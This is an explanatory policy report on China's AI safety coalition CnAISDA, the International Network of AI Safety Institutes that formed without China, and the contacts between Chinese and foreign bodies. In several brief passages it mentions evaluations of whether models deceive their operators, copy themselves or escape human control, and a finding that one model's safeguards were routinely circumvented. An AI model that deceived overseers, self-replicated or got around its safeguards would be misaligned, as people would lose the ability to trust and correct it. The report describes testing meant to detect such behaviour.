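# CnAISDA and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

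## How the network of AI safety institutes formed without China

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or sets standards for the risks of advanced AI. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union joined their institutes, or offices that did similar work, in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). China, a leading developer of advanced AI, was not a member then and still is not. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight Chinese institutions that launched in Paris in February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

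### What an AI safety institute does

The UK and US governments announced their institutes around the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced models that ministers had announced in April 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions for it: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

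An evaluation here is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Britain planned to test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, what harm it might do to society, how easily an attacker could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself without their help. Ministers argued that government had to do some of this work itself, because national security tests require access to very sensitive knowledge. But the institute is not a regulator and was given no power over companies. It does not declare systems safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them.

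The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and its work similarly combined testing, research and guidance. The two institutes soon worked together. In November 2024, TIME reported, they shared findings from a pre-release test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic. Both found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented".

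Japan set up an institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the British and American institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations are central to their work, which also includes research, standards and cooperation. Their cooperation with other countries led to the Network.

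Later members fit the pattern less well. The EU's representative, the AI Office, is a regulator, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre. Resources also differ. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Washington think tank CSIS, put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year and most others at around $10 million. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

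### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan for a network came out of the next summit, which South Korea and the UK co-hosted in May 2024. The network's founding text is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The signatories were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They also said cooperation might include sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring safety incidents, and jointly building evaluations and data sets. Most of these items were qualified by "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", so the text did not commit the signatories to sharing anything specific.

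Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced at the same time that her department would help launch the Network and host a meeting of its institutes near San Francisco. The list of participants, released in September, differed from the list of signatories in that Kenya had joined and Germany and Italy now took part only through the EU.

The network first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US as chair. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), they agreed to work together on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing.

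Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a trial joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model invents things that are not in the material it has to work from. The most useful lesson was that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation could change its result, which is a problem if one government is to rely on another's findings.

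Membership still mostly involves this kind of work. By July 2025 the members had reached their third joint testing exercise, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity strand (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore and the UK published the findings to coincide with a meeting of the Network's directors in Vancouver. The Australian government's list of attendees includes nine of the ten members, all but Kenya.

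### A new name and a narrower focus

At that Vancouver meeting, someone proposed dropping "safety institutes" from the Network's name, now that the UK and the US had rebranded their own institutes. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*) that some members objected and the proposal failed.

The objections did not last long. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the network kept the same members but became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator, which the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented as part of a renewed focus on the science of testing.

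Two months later the members published the points they agreed on. They said evaluators should set their objectives before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and check how systems perform across languages and cultures. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists what the members had not settled, including how much evaluators should disclose when doing so could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

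The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document, a guide for third-party evaluators (organisations that test AI systems they did not build). It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability during a test, keep logs and track down errors. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) named the same ten members as in 2024 and promised further guidance, particularly on agents. The Network does not appear to have met again or admitted anyone since.

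### China at Bletchley and Seoul

The network formed without China even though China had taken part in the summits. The Chinese government sent a vice minister of science and technology to Bletchley with a delegation of academics, although some people had fiercely opposed inviting China. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces concern about the subject among a small group of Chinese scientists to the late 2010s.

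At the Seoul summit, national leaders met by video on 21 May and ministers met in person the next day. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as had happened at Bletchley. The leaders agreed to set up the Network at their meeting, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. China was therefore not invited to the session that produced the founding text.

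China did join the discussions on the second day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions Chinese participants from government, academia, civil society and leading companies. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments for companies. But China did not join the 27 countries and the EU in signing the ministers' statement. The format of the summit therefore explains why China missed the agreement on the Network, but not why it didn't sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

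China still had no designated institute when the San Francisco meeting took place. Two months earlier, Raimondo was asked about Chinese participation in an Associated Press interview and said the organisers were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists" (ABC News, *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*). Individual Chinese experts did join some sessions, but China had no formal standing at the meeting.

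### Why China was absent

The people who know the reasons for the decision have not explained them publicly, so only private guesses are available. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, collected three of these in *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), shortly before the Paris launch, but confirmed none of them.

One possible explanation is bureaucratic delay. China had little precedent for this type of institution, and friction within the government may have slowed the process. The timing is consistent with this, since several experts in Beijing observed in late October and early November 2024 that China had not yet announced an equivalent. DigiChina's contributors thought that the lack of an equivalent had at least partly kept China out of the network.

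That is plausible, but it cannot be the full explanation. Kenya and Australia were both members, yet Allen and Adamson pointed out shortly before the San Francisco meeting that neither had clearly said whether it would establish an institute. Kenya also had not signed the Seoul Statement. The lack of an institute therefore need not have kept China out if the organisers had wanted it in the Network.

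The organisers may also have wanted to limit the network to like-minded partners, which is the explanation best supported by the public documents. The founding text refers to "key partners", and the leaders adopted it in a session without China. The same day, Raimondo spoke of cooperation "with our allies" and of rules written by "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded speech that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

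These remarks show a preference, but there is no public record of China asking to join or of anyone turning it down. Raimondo also told the Associated Press that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. The British government said after the Seoul summit that it looked forward to continued engagement with China.

The last possibility is that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then having the Network exclude it. Such a motive leaves little evidence. The best clue is a website, first archived in September 2024, that used the Chinese name CnAISDA later adopted but listed no people or organisations. Somebody had apparently begun preparing a Chinese body, or at least a name for one, two months before the Network's San Francisco meeting, but nobody announced it in time. Fear of exclusion could explain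 this, but so could slow paperwork, equally well.

The explanations are also compatible. Chinese officials who expected a cold reception would have had less reason to hurry to set up an institute, and the lack of one would have suited organisers who preferred to work with allies.

### The case for and against admitting China

Before the first meeting, outside analysts Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argued in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that some dangers from AI, such as autonomous cyberattacks, threaten every country, and that a broader Network would have more legitimacy and a better chance of producing consistent standards. China matters more than most absent countries because its developers work close to the frontier. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a paper on information sharing within the Network, Thurnherr (2025) made the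 related argument that common standards make it harder for developers to move to whichever country has the weakest requirements. Thurnherr did not apply the point to China, but standards that leave out a major AI power plainly do less to prevent such moves.

One argument against admitting China was rivalry. The US in particular had raised concerns about how China might misuse AI, and members might talk less freely with a competitor present. The British and American institutes also depend heavily on companies that give them access voluntarily. If those companies feared that their secrets would reach a foreign competitor through the Network, they could stop cooperating, and the institutes would lose much of their usefulness. Allen and Adamson favoured opening the Network to more countries in general, but warned that growth could make a small group less nimble and consensus harder to reach.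 They suggested that applicants first show they had something to contribute. China could probably pass a test of technical skill, but the objections to its membership concern trust.

Adan and colleagues proposed dividing the Network into core members with votes, associate members with access to some shared resources, and observers who join particular projects. China could be an associate rather than a core member. If governments would not accept that, they could invite particular Chinese institutions or scientists as observers, perhaps for one project with a fixed end date, to limit the damage if the collaboration failed. The proposed candidates included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and an institute at Tsinghua University. The laboratory, the academy and Tsinghua itself later became part of CnAISDA.

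How far the members could cooperate depends on what information they would have to reveal. Thurnherr sorted information by whether it includes companies' proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
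| Decide case by case | Unfinished research; forecasts of capabilities and risks; test results after a model's release; detailed evaluation methods |
| Do not share through the Network for now | Test results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr had the existing members in mind and counted a leak to a rival state among the risks. If China took part, much of the middle row would presumably move to the bottom row. The top row would change less. Adan and colleagues, drawing on an earlier version of the same work, also judged that most of the items in it carry very little risk.

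Much of the Network's visible output belongs in that top row. The first joint test used a model that Meta had already released for anyone to download, and the 2026 guide is public, so Chinese evaluators can read it. But they have no say in drafting it and miss the experience of running the tests together. This openness weakens the security argument against a limited Chinese role, at least for work of this kind. It doesn't weaken the political argument, which has, if anything, grown stronger. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation.

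Adan and colleagues noted in late 2024 that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join, and it does not appear to have published one since. Allen and Adamson wrote at the time that its members made decisions by default through consensus or by opting in. If that still holds, admitting China is a political choice for the ten current members, and a firm objection from one of them, most obviously the US, would probably keep China out.

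## The Paris launch and the claim to be China's counterpart

### Candidates for the role in 2024

For most of 2024, a foreign government that wanted to deal with a Chinese AI safety institute had several candidates and no official one. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published that October, looked for government-linked Chinese bodies whose work resembled that of the British and American institutes. It recommended five:

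- for evaluations, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry
- for technical research, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory
- for standards, TC260, a committee of the national standards body
- for international cooperation, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)

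Some of them already ran tests like those a foreign institute runs. CAICT's platform checked models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", and one of its benchmarks apparently tested whether models would appeal for rights. The Shanghai laboratory had a benchmark that tested, among other things, whether a model would help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

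Several prominent scientists wanted a single national institute. Elmgren and Guest report in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that in July 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, publicly called for one so that China could take part in the growing network. The same month, the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", which some observers took as a sign that an institute was coming.

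Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. A Shanghai body launched in July. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September and shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" (AISI is the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute). Its head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also proposed something broader. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025), reports that Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations that September with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly analogous to a safety institute. The network's name is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. It is unclear whether CnAISDA grew out of Zeng's proposal or only shares its name.

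The competition probably helps explain why 2024 ended without an announcement. Elmgren and Guest also suggested that a country that wants to lead on AI governance may not want to be seen copying a British and American invention. They expected that any Chinese institute would have to balance domestic interests and look distinctly Chinese, and that it might take the form of a consortium, as CnAISDA later did.

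### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025. Its launch event on 11 February was an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. Some later sources wrongly give June 2025 as the founding date, including one version of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a brief by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The brief's web version gives February.

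The Tsinghua governance institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a laboratory that Yao leads, organised the event. Their account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reports more than 150 registrations and an online audience of over 140,000. Most speakers came from Tsinghua or from bodies linked to the industry ministry. The account also names participants from Western universities, think tanks and an industry group, but none from a foreign safety institute.

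*AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts CnAISDA's eight members into three groups. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are academic institutions. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are government-affiliated think tanks.

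Four of the five bodies that IAPS had recommended are therefore members of CnAISDA, if the Tsinghua institute counts through its university. The fifth, the standards committee TC260, is not a member. Neither are the Beijing and Shanghai bodies that had sought the national role, although CnAISDA's website lists Zeng among its experts.

Singer and colleagues describe CCID as a small player in international AI policy. It provides services to the government and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. They suggest it may be included to give administrative support, or to represent industrial development in a group that otherwise leans towards safety.

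In February 2025 the website listed ten experts without explaining their roles, and DigiChina found no director. The address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues identify four people as the most important, three of them at Tsinghua. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and has warned that advanced AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan leads the governance institute and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public spokesperson, though the website does not mention her. The fourth, Zeng, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

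### The counterpart claim and the government's support

The claim that CnAISDA was China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes appeared in writing before the launch. DigiChina found it on the summit's official list of side events and on the registration page, which called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The website said CnAISDA represented China in dialogue and collaboration with similar institutions abroad.

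Fu made the claim on 10 February at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the summit. Asked why China had not set up a safety institute, Fu answered that it had already set up a network with government support, "which is equivalent to other countries' AISIs", according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Fu said a network would let the many departments, institutions and companies that work on safety all take part. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* adds a lighter reason, that there were already lots of institutes. Xue repeated the claim at the launch the next day, and Fu (2025) repeated it in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an article for the South China Morning Post.

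All of these statements, except possibly the summit's listing, come from the association or people close to it. The listing probably repeated the organisers' own description, so it is not evidence that the French hosts or any foreign institute had accepted the claim.

The Chinese wording is also a little weaker than the English. The Center for International Security and Strategy's Chinese record of Fu's remarks, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), uses the verb *duiying* (对应, "to correspond to"). A body can correspond to the foreign institutes by being their point of contact, without doing the same work.

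The founders claimed government support from the start, but no official confirmed it publicly until five months later. China sent a vice premier to the summit, and state media covered the launch extensively, yet Concordia AI noted that spring that no government representative had publicly endorsed the association. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng spoke at a session that CnAISDA organised during the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Huo, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference called this the first public confirmation by an official.

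Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be the department behind CnAISDA. Huo's appearance fits that suggestion but does not prove it, and it is unclear from the reported remark what the support consisted of. Support would not make CnAISDA a government office, and DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was one, although some members are under ministries and the state supervises all of them. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* calls it "semi-governmental", which is probably about right.

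### What the names mean

CnAISDA's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, or "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the different order may stress safety to foreigners and development at home. They also suggest that "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

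The second suggestion is plausible, but the first is harder to accept because the founders varied the word order in English. The Tsinghua institute's report on the launch uses both orders, and in the BBC's account Fu puts development first.

The word for "safety", *anquan* (安全), matters more because it also means "security" and appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina points out that balancing security with development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so a Chinese body with both "safety" and "development" in its name follows a familiar official formula.

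The double meaning can also affect what Chinese institutions test. According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA members' evaluations range from tests for dangerous abilities, such as advising users on making hazardous chemicals, to tests for outputs that China considers harmful to its national image. A member and a foreign institute could therefore both report testing a model for "safety" but mean quite different things.

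### The founding document and the Network

At the launch, CnAISDA presented an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. It has six points:

1. Build an inclusive global framework in which the United Nations is "the central platform for governance consultations" and safety institutes encourage dialogue and share good practice.
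2. Cooperate against misuse of AI, including disinformation and use by terrorists or organised criminals.
3. Reach scientific agreement on risks and "red lines" (limits that AI systems must not cross), and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research among scientific institutions, companies and governments.
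5. Improve technical safeguards through international research networks, expert panels on risk and the exchange of tools.
6. Help developing countries build their capacity to govern AI, including platforms for safety testing.

The third point is notable because other countries had been moving away from the subject. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. But the English version is again stronger than the Chinese, which mentions early warnings about such systems but not thresholds.

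The introduction lists "evaluation, research, and standard setting" as the work of the foreign institutes. The six points are proposals for what governments, scientists and companies around the world should do together, and none of them assigns evaluation, research or standard setting to CnAISDA.

The document does not mention the Network. Its first point is compatible with membership, since much of the Network's work is discussing common problems and sharing good practice. But the Network is a small group outside the UN, and the document gives safety institutes a supporting role in a system centred on the UN. CnAISDA could join without contradicting this position as long as the Network kept to technical work and did not become the place where governments write global rules. The Network's shift towards measurement since December 2025 has, if anything, made joining easier.

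Singer and colleagues saw the launch as evidence that China was willing to work on these risks outside the UN, its preferred venue, and DigiChina thought it might be a step towards joining the Network. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a report by an attendee, described a more suspicious mood among the Chinese delegation, which saw the Network as an American-led effort to standardise testing within the West and leave China out.

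A country does not become a member just by designating an institute. India has had one since January 2025 and is not among the ten members either.

### How CnAISDA compares with other institutes

The best precedents for CnAISDA are in Canada and France. Both countries divided the work among existing organisations, and Singer and colleagues classify CnAISDA with them. Their October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, updates their findings. The table combines their two accounts with what the UK and US institutes are known to do.

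| | CnAISDA | Other institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Coalition of eight existing institutions, with government support | UK and US: new government bodies. Canada and France: networks of existing organisations |
| Budget | None of its own (October 2025) | UK: about £50 million a year (2024). Most others: around $10 million (2024 estimate) |
| Staff | None of its own (October 2025) | UK: more than 100 full-time (December 2024) |
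| Own evaluations | None (October 2025), though members run their own | UK and US: a central function |
| Access to models | No arrangement announced | UK and US: voluntary access from companies, in some cases before release |
| Foreign liaison | Its main function, but outside the Network (July 2026) | All four belong to the Network, which the UK coordinates |

CnAISDA's resources do not seem to have changed much since. Its newest description of itself, from July 2026, still calls it a "collaborative network" and mentions no director, staff or budget (Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026).

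The gap in evaluations is smaller if the work of CnAISDA's members counts. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published tests of 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory used Inspect, the UK AISI's evaluation software. This testing is close to what a foreign institute does, but the laboratory did it under its own name. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the members' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

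Whether CnAISDA is a counterpart depends partly on how strictly the word is defined. The favourable reading is that it is a real institute organised as a coalition. In a note added to its survey in August 2025, IAPS calls it China's "official AISI counterpart". The Network's own members also differ from one another. Elmgren and Guest point out that the EU's AI Office does almost no research. CnAISDA brings together many of the Chinese experts whom a foreign institute would want to meet, and the institute does not have to guess who has the authority to speak. The coalition also suited the Chinese government, which did not have to choose a winner among the competing bodies.

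Geopolitechs is sceptical, describing CnAISDA as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and as fundamentally different from the British and American institutes. It expected the association to represent China in talks with them but thought a testing role was unlikely in the short term. Singer and colleagues accept the comparison with Canada and France but largely agree with Geopolitechs about CnAISDA's function. In AI Frontiers they call it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

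So far the evidence supports CnAISDA's claim to represent China much better than any claim that it does an institute's work. A coalition with few staff of its own could still do more than represent its members, for example by organising a joint evaluation or setting a common testing standard that they would not have produced separately. The nearest example is an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, released at CnAISDA's WAIC session in July 2025. But CAICT and an industry alliance had issued the original version in December 2024, before CnAISDA launched.

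CnAISDA's stated plans have since broadened. In July 2026 it promised to keep working on evaluation research, safety standards and international dialogue, and it still claimed to represent China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. WAICO was established in Shanghai that July, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction was right.

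## Meetings with British, Singaporean and other institutes

CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes, so its meetings with them are the best evidence of whether they treat it as a counterpart. Chinese and foreign bodies have met fairly often since 2024 to discuss AI, but the known participants were mostly governments or individual experts on the foreign side and ministries or single institutions on the Chinese side. Neither CnAISDA's own accounts of its events nor the main outside studies mention an agreement or joint test between CnAISDA and a foreign institute.

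### Early contacts with Britain and Singapore

In October 2024, four months before CnAISDA launched, UK AISI met the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, one of the bodies that hoped to become China's national institute. Elmgren and Guest report that the Beijing institute hosted the meeting, but don't say what the two sides discussed or whether it led to anything. UK AISI probably approached other Chinese bodies too, since Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that it had previously reached out to Chinese "organizations". Both reports come from outside analysts rather than from the institutes.

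The October meeting is weak evidence about CnAISDA's standing, since the Beijing institute never became a member. But it shows that UK AISI was willing to talk to a similar Chinese body when China had no official institute.

Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, to raise AI safety during his visit to China the same month. Singer argued that neither country wants AI to help terrorists develop a bioweapon, or wants a powerful system that lies to its developers. Singer suggested that the two governments agree on how their AI safety authorities would meet in an emergency, and that both fund research on how to verify developers' safety tests. But technical exchanges might also improve China's AI capabilities, Singer warned. This risk helps explain why meetings have been easier to arrange than joint tests.

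By June 2025, Singapore had worked with BAAI, one of CnAISDA's eight members, on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This is the closest to joint testing among the reported contacts. However, Singer and colleagues mention it only in passing, and they credit Singapore in general rather than its safety institute. There is also no sign that BAAI was acting for CnAISDA.

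Singapore also involved Chinese scholars in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a 2025 document that more than 100 experts contributed to. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), the drafting committee included Xue Lan, one of CnAISDA's leading figures, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The document is an agreement among experts about what to study, so it does not commit any institutes to work together.

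### The UK–China government dialogue

The British and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the chairs as Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office. The Chinese side also included the National Development and Reform Commission, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The British side included officials from the science and business departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy.

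The ministry's list includes neither CnAISDA nor UK AISI, but it includes the departments closest to them. UK AISI is part of the science department. On the Chinese side, an official from the commission publicly confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA two months later, and two CnAISDA members, CAICT and CCID, are under the industry ministry. The officials at the meeting could therefore have discussed cooperation between the institutes, but there is no evidence that they did.

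The reported results were modest. Both sides supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation", and agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance and to help developing countries build their capacity. They announced no joint testing. Sun (2025) reported much the same in *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*, but wrote for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, so the article is not independent confirmation.

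The British government does not appear to have published its own account. Concordia AI thought that frontier AI safety may have been on the agenda, given Britain's interest in it, but could not confirm this. A few days earlier, the Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, had called for international cooperation and risk testing, but also complained that "some in the UK" were overstretching the concept of national security.

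China Daily (2025) reports that Jones also led the British delegation that day to the World Internet Conference, a Chinese organisation that runs events, publishes research on internet issues and has its own AI committee. Nobody seems to have reported a meeting between the delegation and CnAISDA. The visit was an obvious chance to use the new association, since the delegation had come to Beijing to discuss AI, but CnAISDA's stated role is to deal with foreign institutes rather than foreign ministries.

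A second round may have taken place exactly a year later. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026. MLex based the item on an official statement in Chinese, which suggests that the meeting took place. But the chairs, departments and results are nearly identical to those of 2025, so the item could be a misdated report of the first round. The summary doesn't mention either institute.

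Relations between the two governments had already improved by then. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, visited China in January 2026. That June the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said Britain was willing to deepen cooperation in fields including AI, according to *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This account, too, is Chinese and does not mention a safety institute.

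Britain has an established way of working with foreign institutes. After a debate on economic talks with China in January 2025, a minister answered a question about AI governance in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, citing UK AISI's "strong bilateral links" with its counterparts overseas. In June 2026 a science minister told the House of Lords that partnerships with "national AI security institutes worldwide" were part of British policy (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It is unclear whether the government would count CnAISDA as one of these institutes.

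### CnAISDA at the 2025 World AI Conference

CnAISDA's first major public activity after its launch was a three-hour plenary session at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI notes that none of the conference's main sessions had previously focused on safety. The speakers included the prominent foreign computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson, as well as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the heads of CAICT and CCID. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Foreign institutes test for some of the same dangers.

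The session didn't give CnAISDA an institutional partner, since none of the foreign speakers whom Concordia AI names represented a safety institute. Bengio came closest, having led the International AI Safety Report, which the British government initiated to survey the evidence on AI risks. AI Frontiers describes well-attended panels on subjects such as technical verification and the risks from AI agents, and suggests that many in the Chinese audience were hearing these ideas for the first time.

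The updated company commitments released at the session added a promise to join global dialogues on AI safety and share good practice in managing risks. Five more companies signed, although AI Frontiers points out that DeepSeek, the best-known original signatory, was missing from the second round. WAIC also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise. CnAISDA would be a natural body to pursue this, but the plan did not identify anyone to carry it out.

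The association's leaders also had other channels. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying signed a statement with Hinton and Bengio in Shanghai the same week, calling for verifiable "red lines" on AI behaviour. The statement came from a series of scientists' meetings that began in 2023. Two Tsinghua centres also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. These exchanges depend on personal and university ties older than CnAISDA and would probably continue without it.

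### British testing software in Shanghai

Foreign methods have also reached China without formal contact. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used UK AISI's Inspect software in its July 2025 tests. UK AISI had made the software open source, according to its *Fourth progress report*, so the laboratory did not need an agreement or a meeting with the institute to use it.

The laboratory based the tests on a risk framework it had written with Concordia AI. The framework sets warning indicators and red lines for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, AI research that escapes human control, and collusion between systems. Concordia AI thinks the framework resembles safety frameworks used elsewhere. As a co-author, Concordia is not a neutral judge, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also saw the laboratory moving closer to British and American practice in the risks it studied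 and its methods.

Singer and colleagues consider this kind of influence promising because, they argue, safety practices may last longer when Chinese institutions adopt them for their own reasons than when an international agreement prescribes them. The Chinese company commitments are another example of this influence, since they closely follow the ones that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. But according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025.

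Using Inspect in both countries would not remove all the differences in set-up that caused problems in the Network's first joint test, so British and Chinese evaluators would still have to compare their procedures before either could rely on the other's findings. Inspect would make a joint test easier to organise, but Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to struggle to find foreign institutes willing to take part.

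### The closed-door dialogue of July 2026

The closest event to a meeting of institutes was an evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, which CnAISDA organised during WAIC on 18 July 2026. The Institute for AI International Governance, one of the co-hosts, reports that more than 70 people took part, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations to WAIC from the UK, the US, Singapore, South Korea, India, the Netherlands and other countries. Of these named countries, the UK, the US, Singapore and South Korea belong to the Network, and the Netherlands is represented there through the EU.

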